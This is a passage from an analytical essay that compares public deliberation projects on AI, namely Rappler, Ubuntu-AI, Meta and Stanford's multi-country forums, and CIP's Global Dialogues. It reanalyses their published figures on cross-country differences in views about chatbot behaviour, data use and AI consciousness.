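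OpenAI reported that people in the team's roundtables were interested in using AI to improve democratic processes but cautious about how much power to give the systems and their developers. At the meeting in Taiwan, most people agreed that AI companies should not decide whether an output was biased, but they disagreed about who should. They also debated whether AI should adapt its answers to local views, and most settled on letting users switch between versions.

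### Rappler: conversations within a community

Rappler began with the hypothesis that a one-size-fits-all consultation would be inadequate. It based this partly on its experience with social media, where platforms had failed to invest in the staff and technology needed to understand local concerns, and people in the Global South had suffered the worst consequences.

Its team therefore offered several ways to take part. Some people typed in aiDialogue, a chat room where ChatGPT played a moderator called Rai. Rappler (2023) launched it that September to gather the public's views and draft policy ideas from them. Others spoke in focus groups with human moderators, online or in person. Offering both let people with poor internet access join in and let the team see whether participants expressed themselves differently in speech and in writing.

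Rappler put people in small private groups with others who shared their demographics, whereas Stanford's platform assigns people to rooms at random. A group of fishers can talk about prices and patrol boats without explaining either, and a young worker may speak more freely if her manager isn't there. But nobody in the room may challenge an assumption they all share. Rappler's stated reason for the format was that small groups made it easier to trace each policy idea to what participants had said.

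In this process, one person could describe a problem, another could add to it, and the moderator could ask what they meant, which suits people who work out their opinions by talking. The discussion still had to end as a list of rules, and a language model wrote the first draft. By October 2023, 15 sessions had produced 95 policy ideas. Rappler found that the model struggled to write enforceable policies and that human experts had to add detail.

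Participants could see that an AI moderator would reach more people, but more of them found the human-moderated sessions engaging, meaningful and trustworthy. They also said that these sessions made them feel heard. Rappler describes this as initial feedback and gives no numbers. It is still useful evidence against assuming that a chatbot can replace a moderator if it asks the right follow-up questions. (The team also lost some of what people said to transcription errors, so the format that participants preferred was the harder one to record.)

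Rappler has since changed what Rai does. *Advancing dialogue with the help of AI*, a DW Akademie interview about the project, describes Rai as a chatbot that answers mainly from Rappler's reporting and offers a Filipino and Asian perspective on world events. The AI-moderated focus groups remain an experiment.

### Ubuntu-AI: craft knowledge as a contribution

Ubuntu-AI changed the question as well as the format. OpenAI had asked for democratic deliberation on matters such as which questions an AI should refuse. Ron Eglash and Audrey Bennett, professors at the University of Michigan, proposed studying who profits from AI instead. OpenAI agreed, according to the university's *Ubuntu-AI*.

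*Interim Report for Ubuntu-AI* (Nayebare, Eglash and colleagues, 2023) describes a double bind for African artists. If they let AI companies use their work, they may get nothing in return. If they refuse, AI systems will have no information about them. When the team asked an AI-driven website for sample questions about African art, most of the questions it gave concerned Europe, such as when Picasso became influenced by African art.

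Artists uploaded pictures of their work to the team's platform and explained how and why they made it. They also wrote questions whose answers could lead people to that work, such as which plants make the dyes in adinkra, a printed cloth from Ghana. Developers could use these questions to test a model trained on the collection. African non-governmental organisations checked who the contributors were. Visitors to the site could contact artists to buy or license their work.

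A dyer who took part contributed what she knew, and nobody voted on it. Her account of a dye could be included alongside a different one from another town, and both could be right. This suits craft knowledge far better than a rating scale would, but it leaves some questions about whose knowledge it is unanswered. A pattern may belong to a whole community, so checking that a weaver is genuine doesn't show that she has the right to license the pattern.

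The team set aside $40,000 of OpenAI's money and planned to give $1,000 to one artist, chosen by lottery, each week for 40 weeks. It reasoned that splitting the money equally among 40,000 contributors would give each a dollar, less than the cost of sending it. But the platform attracted about 400 contributors, from Nigeria, Ghana, Uganda, South Africa, Kenya, Namibia and Côte d'Ivoire, so an equal split would have given each about $100. Under the lottery, at least 360 would get nothing from the fund, although they might still find a buyer through the site.

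The team linked the lottery to pooling resources and to ubuntu, an African idea often summarised as "I am because we are". It conceded that a lottery seems rather individualistic and planned to let groups combine their tickets. Ubuntu is a southern African word, so even this locally inspired design applied one region's idea to Ghanaians and Ivorians. They may not have minded, since many societies pool money, but the interim report doesn't describe the team asking them.

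Contributors also did not yet control the platform. They could comment on one another's work, and the team hoped to add deliberation software and eventually hand over ownership. Nayebare and colleagues called the democratic side "relatively shallow" so far, which is fair, since Ubuntu-AI had built a promising way to recognise people's knowledge but not yet a way for them to make decisions together.

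### Local fit and comparison

Results from a process designed for one society are hard to compare with results from another, and how much that matters depends on who is using them. Taiwan's ministry wanted to know what people in Taiwan would accept in a Taiwanese law, so it didn't matter much that nobody had asked Brazilians about the same proposals. A company that plans to release one chatbot in Taiwan and the Philippines needs to know how views in the two places differ, and it can't learn that by comparing Taiwan's percentages with Rappler's 95 ideas.

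Organisers can combine local and international processes. Taiwan's ministry has held its own assemblies and, according to the Collective Intelligence Project, has also used findings from Global Dialogues, a pooled international exercise. Devine and colleagues suggest a more ambitious combination, in which many regions hold consultations in formats adapted to local cultures and machine translation helps to connect them. Their pilot could have tried this on a small scale by having the youth group and the Taiwanese group vote on ten identical statements as well as their own. With good translations, the team could then have compared the answers directly.

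Local knowledge can also be useful elsewhere without any comparison of national opinions. For example, a developer could ask several models one of Ubuntu-AI's questions, such as which plants make adinkra dyes, and Ghanaian dyers could mark the answers.

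## Where countries disagreed and how the reports explained it

Meta's 2023 forum is the best source on disagreement between countries, because participants in all four countries rated the same proposals and Chang and colleagues published each country's results next to those of its control group. Some proposals dealt with culture fairly directly, as they covered whose perspectives a chatbot should draw on when it explains a topic.

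### Whose perspectives a chatbot should give

| Support after discussion for drawing on | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International organisations, even against local or national views | 62% | 63% | 55% | 55% |
| National organisations, unless their views conflict with human rights | 61% | 70% | 68% | 62% |
| National organisations, regardless of their human rights records | 44% | 30% | 34% | 39% |
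| Local organisations, with the same "unless" | 57% | 68% | 64% | 63% |
| Local organisations, with the same "regardless" | 46% | 27% | 29% | 41% |
| The country where the chatbot was created | 77% | 51% | 48% | 58% |
| Local media and national guidance, even against the chatbot maker's values | 62% | 71% | 75% | 64% |

Chang and colleagues write that only the two "regardless" proposals lacked majority approval across all countries. But their table shows that fewer than half of the Spaniards supported a third proposal, using the perspectives of the country where the chatbot was created. They may have meant that only the "regardless" proposals failed in every country, which is correct.

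The report's conclusion that respect for human rights mattered most to participants fits Germany better than Brazil. German support for national organisations was 40 percentage points higher with a human-rights condition ("unless") than without one ("regardless"). The gap was 34 points in Spain, 24 in the United States and 18 in Brazil. Before the discussions, Brazilians supported the two versions almost equally (53.4% and 53.5%), and the proposal they liked best had no human-rights condition.

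The summary of a related question, about chatbots' sources of information, also understates a difference. It describes support for national organisations as "slightly" lower than for other sources, except in Brazil. The difference was 6 points in the United States but 33 in Germany.

### Why 77% of Brazilians chose the chatbot's home country

Americans were 20 points less keen on the idea than Brazilians, even though the country of creation would be the United States for most of the chatbots that Brazilians use. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. A random sample of 336 people would have a margin of error of about five points, and a separate Brazilian control group rated the proposal almost as highly as the participants did. The control group's average was 7.2 out of 10 before the forum and 7.3 after, compared with 7.7 both times for participants.

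Brazilians may have sincerely supported the proposal. They were the most positive about AI of the four groups and may think well of the countries that lead in building it. But 62% of them also wanted chatbots to cite local media and national guidance that contradicted the maker's values, so at least about 40% must have supported both proposals.

The English wording of the proposal allows several readings. A chatbot would give "the tradeoffs to a topic from the country in which they were created". One person could take this as a call for openness about where a chatbot's outlook comes from, while another could picture a chatbot made in Brazil. Grammatically, "they" could also refer to the trade-offs.

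A translator may have had to resolve that last ambiguity. Portuguese participles agree in gender with the noun they describe, so *criados* would refer to the chatbots, while *criadas* would refer to the trade-offs if the translator had called them *vantagens e desvantagens*. A Spanish translator would have faced the same choice, but a German one could have kept the ambiguity.

Brazilians may also have given higher ratings in general. Across the 34 proposals that participants rated from strong opposition to strong support, the Brazilian average after the discussions was 6.4, compared with 6.1 in Spain, 6.0 in the United States and 5.8 in Germany. Brazilian ratings were therefore about half a point higher overall, but 1.3 to 2.1 points higher on the country of creation, so a general tendency to rate higher could explain at most about a third of that gap.

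Another pair of proposals supports the idea that some Brazilians tended to agree with whatever they read. One would train chatbots to limit conversations to friendly companionship, and the other would let users interact with chatbots in any legal way. The two are hard, though not impossible, to reconcile. At least 42% of Brazilians supported both, compared with at least 25% of people in Germany, 24% in Spain and 15% in the United States. But Brazilians didn't agree with every proposal, as only 24% wanted chatbots to be as human-like as possible without the user's knowledge.

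Stanford could test these explanations without holding another forum. It could show random groups of Brazilians versions of the proposal that name the United States, China or Brazil. If support fell sharply for the American and Chinese versions, people had probably pictured a Brazilian chatbot when they answered the original. A reversed version, saying that chatbots should not use the perspectives of their home country, would show how many people agree with both the proposal and its opposite. It would also help to interview people about what they thought the sentence meant, and to read the transcripts of the Brazilian discussions, which Stanford already has.

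Without any of this, the most likely explanation is that the sentence was confusing and that Brazilians did feel warmly towards AI, but only moderately. Meta would be unwise to read the figure as Brazilians asking for American perspectives.

### Whether discussion brought the countries together

Participants in all four countries became more positive about AI over the weekend. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose from 78% to 82% in Brazil, from 56% to 61% in Germany, from 66% to 75% in Spain and from 50% to 54% in the United States. Yet the gap between Brazilians and Americans stayed at about 28 points.

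Chang and colleagues didn't measure whether the countries converged, but their tables contain the data needed to do so. The gap between the highest and lowest country averages narrowed on 23 of 35 proposals rated on the 0–10 scale and widened on 12. The control groups, which had no discussion, provide a comparison over the same period.

| Proposal | Participants' gap, before and after | Control groups' gap, before and after |
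|---|---|---|
| Use international organisations' perspectives | 1.52 → 0.60 | 1.15 → 1.16 |
| Use national organisations' perspectives regardless of human rights | 1.96 → 1.11 | 1.53 → 1.53 |
| Use the perspectives of the country of creation | 2.56 → 2.08 | 1.73 → 1.85 |
| Allow any use, including romance, if users are informed | 0.86 → 0.39 | 0.54 → 0.65 |
| Use online activity to personalise the chatbot | 2.97 → 2.81 | 2.11 → 1.99 |
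| Use conversational tactics to draw out deep feelings, if users are informed | 0.99 → 1.49 | 0.79 → 1.18 |
| Be predictable and inoffensive by default | 0.52 → 1.04 | 0.51 → 0.50 |
| Average of all 35 | 1.15 → 0.99 | 0.89 → 0.94 |

On average, participants in the four countries moved slightly closer together, and the control groups moved slightly further apart. This suggests that discussion caused some convergence. However, the participants started further apart than the control groups and finished about as far apart as them, so the forum may mostly have removed an initial difference that came from who chose to attend. Without each person's answers, we can't tell whether changes this small are more than chance.

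Each country's participants talked only among themselves, so people in Germany could not have persuaded people in Brazil. The four groups shared the same proposals, briefings and lists of pros and cons, and any convergence probably came from those. People who find the briefings fair will see this as better-informed opinion, but someone who thinks the briefings left out an important tradition could see it as participants adopting the organisers' way of looking at the subject.

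The clearest case concerns international organisations. Brazilians' average rating fell by 0.72, from 7.49 to 6.77, while the Brazilian control group's fell by only 0.17. Subtracting the control group's change (a method called difference in differences) gives an effect of −0.55 for the forum. The same calculation for Spain gives +0.49. Both effects are statistically significant, and they brought Brazil, the most enthusiastic country, and Spain, the least enthusiastic, closer together.

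Of the 144 effects calculated this way across the four countries, 30 were significant, when chance alone would produce about seven. Spain had 11, Germany eight, Brazil seven and the United States four. The forum therefore changed some opinions, but a large effect doesn't always mean that participants changed their views a lot. Germany's largest effect was +1.01, for relying mainly on the user's national organisations as sources. German participants' ratings rose by 0.48, and the other 0.53 came from an unexplained fall in the control group, which took no part in the event.

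Discussion changed views most consistently on proposals about data. Participants in every country became less willing to let chatbots use past conversations without telling the user. Compared with the control groups, the effect ranged from −0.46 in Germany, which wasn't significant, to −1.15 in Brazil. The gap between countries still grew slightly because the Germans, who were the most opposed at the start, became more opposed.

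The countries diverged on two other questions. At first, between 20% and 34% of participants in each country wanted a chatbot to disclose that it was a chatbot in every response. By the end, this had fallen to 6% in Spain and 12% in Germany, but 27% of Brazilian participants still wanted it. Spanish participants began as the least favourable to human-like chatbots (38%) and finished as the only group with a majority in favour (54%).

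Chang and colleagues describe the second change as 16% of Spanish participants changing their minds. But some of those participants had been undecided, since "don't know" answers fell from 6.6% to 0.9%. Undecided people forming an opinion also inflates other percentages. American support for keeping entertaining chatbots within their role rose by nearly 16 points while opposition fell by less than three, so most of the rise came from people who had been undecided.

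Learning facts doesn't explain the pattern either. Brazilians improved least on the knowledge questions, and did slightly worse than before on how chatbots work, but the forum changed their opinions on seven proposals. Americans improved by more than twice as much, but changed their opinions on only four. Brazilians' opinions may have changed because of arguments or other people's experiences, which a factual quiz wouldn't measure.

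### Disagreement inside countries

National averages can be similar even when people within a country disagree strongly. After the discussions, support for letting informed users do anything they liked with chatbots, including romance, was 38% in Brazil and 37% in Germany, Spain and the United States. But before the discussions, support for a group of proposals that included this one had been 20 to 40 points higher among Americans under 45 than among older Americans. Chang and colleagues say that American age differences on these questions persisted afterwards, so younger Americans may have agreed more with young Germans than with older Americans.

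The gap between men and women also varied by country. In Germany, about 60% of men and 35% of women thought chatbots should be able to give offensive responses in certain circumstances, and discussion barely narrowed the gap. In Brazil, men and women were no more than 14 points apart on any proposal. This could be a cultural difference worth studying, but a comparison of national averages would not show it.

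### The five countries of 2024

In the October 2024 forum, participants from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey considered 19 proposals. According to Stanford CDDRL, they deliberated in English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic, so the Nigerians and South Africans presumably took part in English.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that participants supported AI agents that remember earlier conversations, especially if users know about it and can control it. They wanted users to make active choices about memory, rather than having it on by default or being asked only once. They preferred agents tailored to a culture or region over standardised ones, and they favoured human-like agents that can respond to emotional cues.

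On that last result, much of the apparent contrast between these countries and the four in 2023 may come from a change in the question. Spain was the only one of the four where a majority supported human-like chatbots. But in each of the four, between 61% and 76% of participants supported a proposal about emotional cues, as long as the user was informed.

In 2023, agreement that "people will feel less lonely" with chatbots rose after the discussions by 11 points in Spain and 8 in Germany, but hardly at all in Brazil. Stanford CDDRL lists a nearly identical statement about AI among those that lost approval in 2024. People in the second group of countries may have had different ideas about what cures loneliness, or a year of using chatbots or a different briefing could have made them more sceptical.

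These two summaries don't show how the five countries differed from one another. Stanford CDDRL describes the forum as five independent deliberations, but it reports nearly all the findings for "participants" as a whole. The exception is that the share of Turkish participants who had used AI rose from almost 70% to 84%. The summary could have read the same if Indians and Nigerians had been enthusiastic about human-like agents and Saudis had disliked them. It also reports that gender did not consistently influence the ratings, but it doesn't discuss the surprising contrast with Germany in 2023.

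*Deliberating AI in India*, by Serban, examines a national forum, starting from a baseline survey of 1,068 people. Before deliberating, participants were very excited about using AI to gather information and least excited about using it for social interaction. An analysis of one country can show this distinction, which a general finding that people in the Global South like human-like agents would hide.

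### India and the United States in 2025

The Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025 compared two very different countries, but its organisers emphasised agreement. Meta reports that participants supported using AI agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks but were cautious about complex medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier tasks if the agent protected their privacy and needed their final approval.

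Participants in both countries also preferred culturally tailored agents to standardised ones. They wanted an agent to learn about a user's culture from the user instead of guessing from location or language. Location would be a poor guide to the culture of a Tamil speaker in Delhi, for example, or a Korean American in Texas.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* adds that academics from Ashoka University and an institute of technology in Jodhpur helped vet the briefings. This is stronger evidence that Indian concerns reached the agenda than the 2023 forum's unnamed committee provided. But neither organisation's account gives separate percentages for India and the United States. Support of 55% in one country and 90% in the other would count as agreement in both, and a company designing the default setting would want to know which country had the lower support.

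### Who thinks AI might be conscious

The best-known disagreement in Global Dialogues is over whether AI can seem conscious. Agnew reports that 36.3% of 1,023 participants had at some point found an AI to seem genuinely conscious or understanding. She describes this as one in three people having considered that AI might be conscious.

The question seems to have asked about more than consciousness. The Collective Intelligence Project describes the same 36.3% as people who had felt that an AI "truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious". Someone could answer yes because a chatbot had given good advice after a break-up, without believing that it had experiences. One example participants gave was that the AI had provided "the feedback I expected", which is a much weaker claim than that it seemed conscious.

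Agnew compares cultures using a divergence score, which normally measures how far groups differ in their support for an answer. The score was 0.327 for sceptics and 0.239 for believers. She suggests that scepticism may depend on cultural or religious worldviews, while the experience of AI consciousness may be more universal once people are open to it. However, her post doesn't give the formula for these scores, and their meaning depends on it.

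The simplest measure would be the gap between regions in the share of people who gave each answer. If 20% of people in one region and 50% in another said yes, then 80% and 50% said no, so the gap is 30 points for both answers. The standard deviation would also be the same for both, because with only two answers the share saying no is always 100% minus the share saying yes. On either measure, sceptics and believers would have had identical scores unless CIP used different regions for each.

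Dividing the spread by each answer's average support wouldn't produce Agnew's result either. Believers were the smaller group, so their score would have been about 1.75 times the sceptics', but Agnew reports a higher score for the sceptics.

The score may instead describe how people in different groups voted on participants' written explanations, which would fit the way Remesh works. A flat statement such as "a machine can never be conscious" is likely to divide voters more than "it slowly changed its tone", even among voters from the same town. The higher score for sceptics could then result from how they wrote, in which case it would not be evidence that their views depend more on culture.

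Agnew says that believers explained their answers by describing personal experiences, while sceptics tended to reject the idea outright. The question itself would have produced much of that difference in any culture, because only people who answered yes had an experience to describe.

She also reports that respondents in Arabic-speaking regions categorically rejected AI consciousness while those in Southern Europe were open to it, one of the sharpest cultural divides in the data. She gives no percentages for either group. In a sample of 1,023 that matched the world's population, about 60 people would live in Arabic-speaking countries and about 20 in Southern Europe. Even with random sampling, the margins of error would be roughly 12 and 22 percentage points, so only a very large difference would stand out. Hadfield and Konya also found that these samples match the population rather poorly.

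If the difference is real, religion is a plausible explanation, since many religious people believe that only God can give a being a soul. But that belief is also common among Catholics in Southern Europe. The Arabic translation may have sounded more like a question about souls than the Italian or Spanish one did, or Arabic speakers may have used chatbots less for emotional support.

CIP could test the religious explanation because its surveys already record religion as well as country. If Islam accounts for the scepticism, Indonesian Muslims should answer more like Egyptian Muslims than like Indonesian Christians. If the Arabic wording accounts for it, they should answer like other Indonesians. CIP would have to combine several rounds to have enough people, and compare participants who use chatbots about equally often.

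### Regional differences in trust

The sixth round of Global Dialogues covered trust in AI agents. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that trust "varies dramatically across regions". It says Asians trusted AI companies more and government less, while Europeans did the reverse. Africans and Middle Easterners had moderate trust in AI and strongly wanted human oversight. North Americans were optimistic about innovation but sceptical about accountability.

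The only regional percentage in this account is for Asia, where about one in three people said they generally trusted AI companies. In the Collective Intelligence Project's 2025 index, about 34% of participants worldwide did. The worldwide figure covers the year and not just the sixth round, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but the figure for Asia doesn't look high beside it. European trust may have been much lower, but readers can't judge that without the European percentage.

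### How the reports explained the differences

In the 2023 report, Chang and colleagues compare the four countries on 12 questions but don't explain any of the differences between countries. They do interpret differences between proposals, usually by pointing out that participants wanted users to know about or consent to something. They also break down each country's results by sex, age, education and experience with chatbots, but don't test whether these explain the gaps between countries.

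The reports' caution about explaining these differences is better than inventing national characters for Germans and Brazilians, but it leaves readers to supply their own explanations, and the obvious ones can be wrong. For example, 65% of Brazilian participants and 32% of German participants supported using people's online activity to personalise a chatbot. German attitudes to privacy and the country's history of state surveillance may well explain the gap, but age could also contribute. Half the German participants were over 54, and in Brazil participants over 54 became less supportive of several proposals about user data. Comparing Germans and Brazilians in their thirties would be an easy first test of whether age matters.

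The change in Spanish participants' views on human-like chatbots has no obvious explanation. Each country held the forum only once, so something specific to that weekend could be mistaken for a national characteristic. If the Spanish participants had their own panel of experts and one of them argued well for human-like chatbots, the result would look much the same as if Spaniards particularly liked such chatbots. A second forum in Spain, with different experts, would help distinguish between these explanations.

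Agnew offered culture and religion as an explanation, using words such as "may" and "perhaps" to mark it as conjecture. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) was bolder, but its account of the sixth round still describes as an "intuition" its explanation that people trust chatbots highly because they trust whatever responds to them consistently. Both explanations are honestly labelled, but neither account includes a test that could have shown its explanation to be wrong, even though CIP has much of the data it would need.

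Participants' own reasons would be the best evidence, because two countries can give a proposal the same rating for different reasons. Chang and colleagues promised to publish the arguments in later reports. They mention a qualitative section that begins to explain why people changed their minds, but their table of contents lists no such section. The closest thing is a short passage in the conclusion, where they report worries about bias, misinformation and possible human rights violations but pool all four countries, so readers can't tell whether Germans and Brazilians had the same worries. The Behavioral Insights Team's public summaries of the discussions also combined the countries, apart from an occasional quotation.

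After the 2024 forum, Stanford CDDRL again left participants' reasoning to future reports. It already had the transcripts, and even twenty anonymous quotations from each country on a single proposal would have shown readers more about culture than another table of averages. Transcripts in several languages do take a long time to analyse, and the results are harder to report briefly than percentages.

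### What Meta and CIP did with the results

According to Broxmeyer, Meta published the 2023 results so that other companies, researchers and governments could use them. The calculations about convergence here all depend on the published results.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab later reported that, after feedback, Meta would say more about how it acted on results, and the lab would hold calls to tell past participants about the findings and Meta's response. Meta was also supporting independent researchers around the world who would evaluate the forum data and publish papers. Those researchers could do a lot to explain differences between countries if they can see the transcripts as well as the ratings.

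Meta says it works with teams across the company to bring the findings into product and policy decisions, and that this can take time. Its example of a product change, mute assist, did not involve differences between countries. Neither that account nor Meta's page on the 2025 forum describes a chatbot or agent that behaves differently in Germany and Brazil because people there had different opinions.

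When the proposal about online activity required the user's permission, majorities supported it in every country, from 58% in Germany to 83% in Brazil. A company such as Meta can satisfy most people in all four countries by asking first, and those who object can say no. Asking permission works much less well for a question such as whose perspectives a chatbot should present on a disputed topic, because the company has to choose a default and most people will probably never change it.

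Agnew writes that CIP is using Global Dialogues as a standard for testing "digital twins", AI systems that simulate how particular people would respond. The tests measure how well language models predict the answers of specific demographic groups in different cultures. They could show, for example, that a model wrongly predicts Nigerians will answer like Californians. But if the few Nigerians in the sample are unrepresentative, a model that accurately predicts most Nigerians' answers could fail.

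The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) is also building a framework to check whether AI agents act as people would want, for example in how they balance asking permission against speed. CIP reports that about eight in ten participants in the sixth round preferred agents that ask before acting in high-stakes situations. Developers can easily turn this worldwide figure into a test, but they can't use it to decide whether an agent should ask more often in Lagos than in Seoul.

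The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) runs Weval, a platform for evaluating AI models on matters such as cultural competence and moral reasoning. CIP's strongest claim is that in 2025 these evaluations influenced model tuning, safety decisions and release planning, and gave the governments of India, Taiwan and Sri Lanka independent assessments. If so, CIP has had more influence on AI models than most public consultations do. But the claim is about Weval as a whole, so it doesn't establish that any developer changed a model because people in two countries disagreed.
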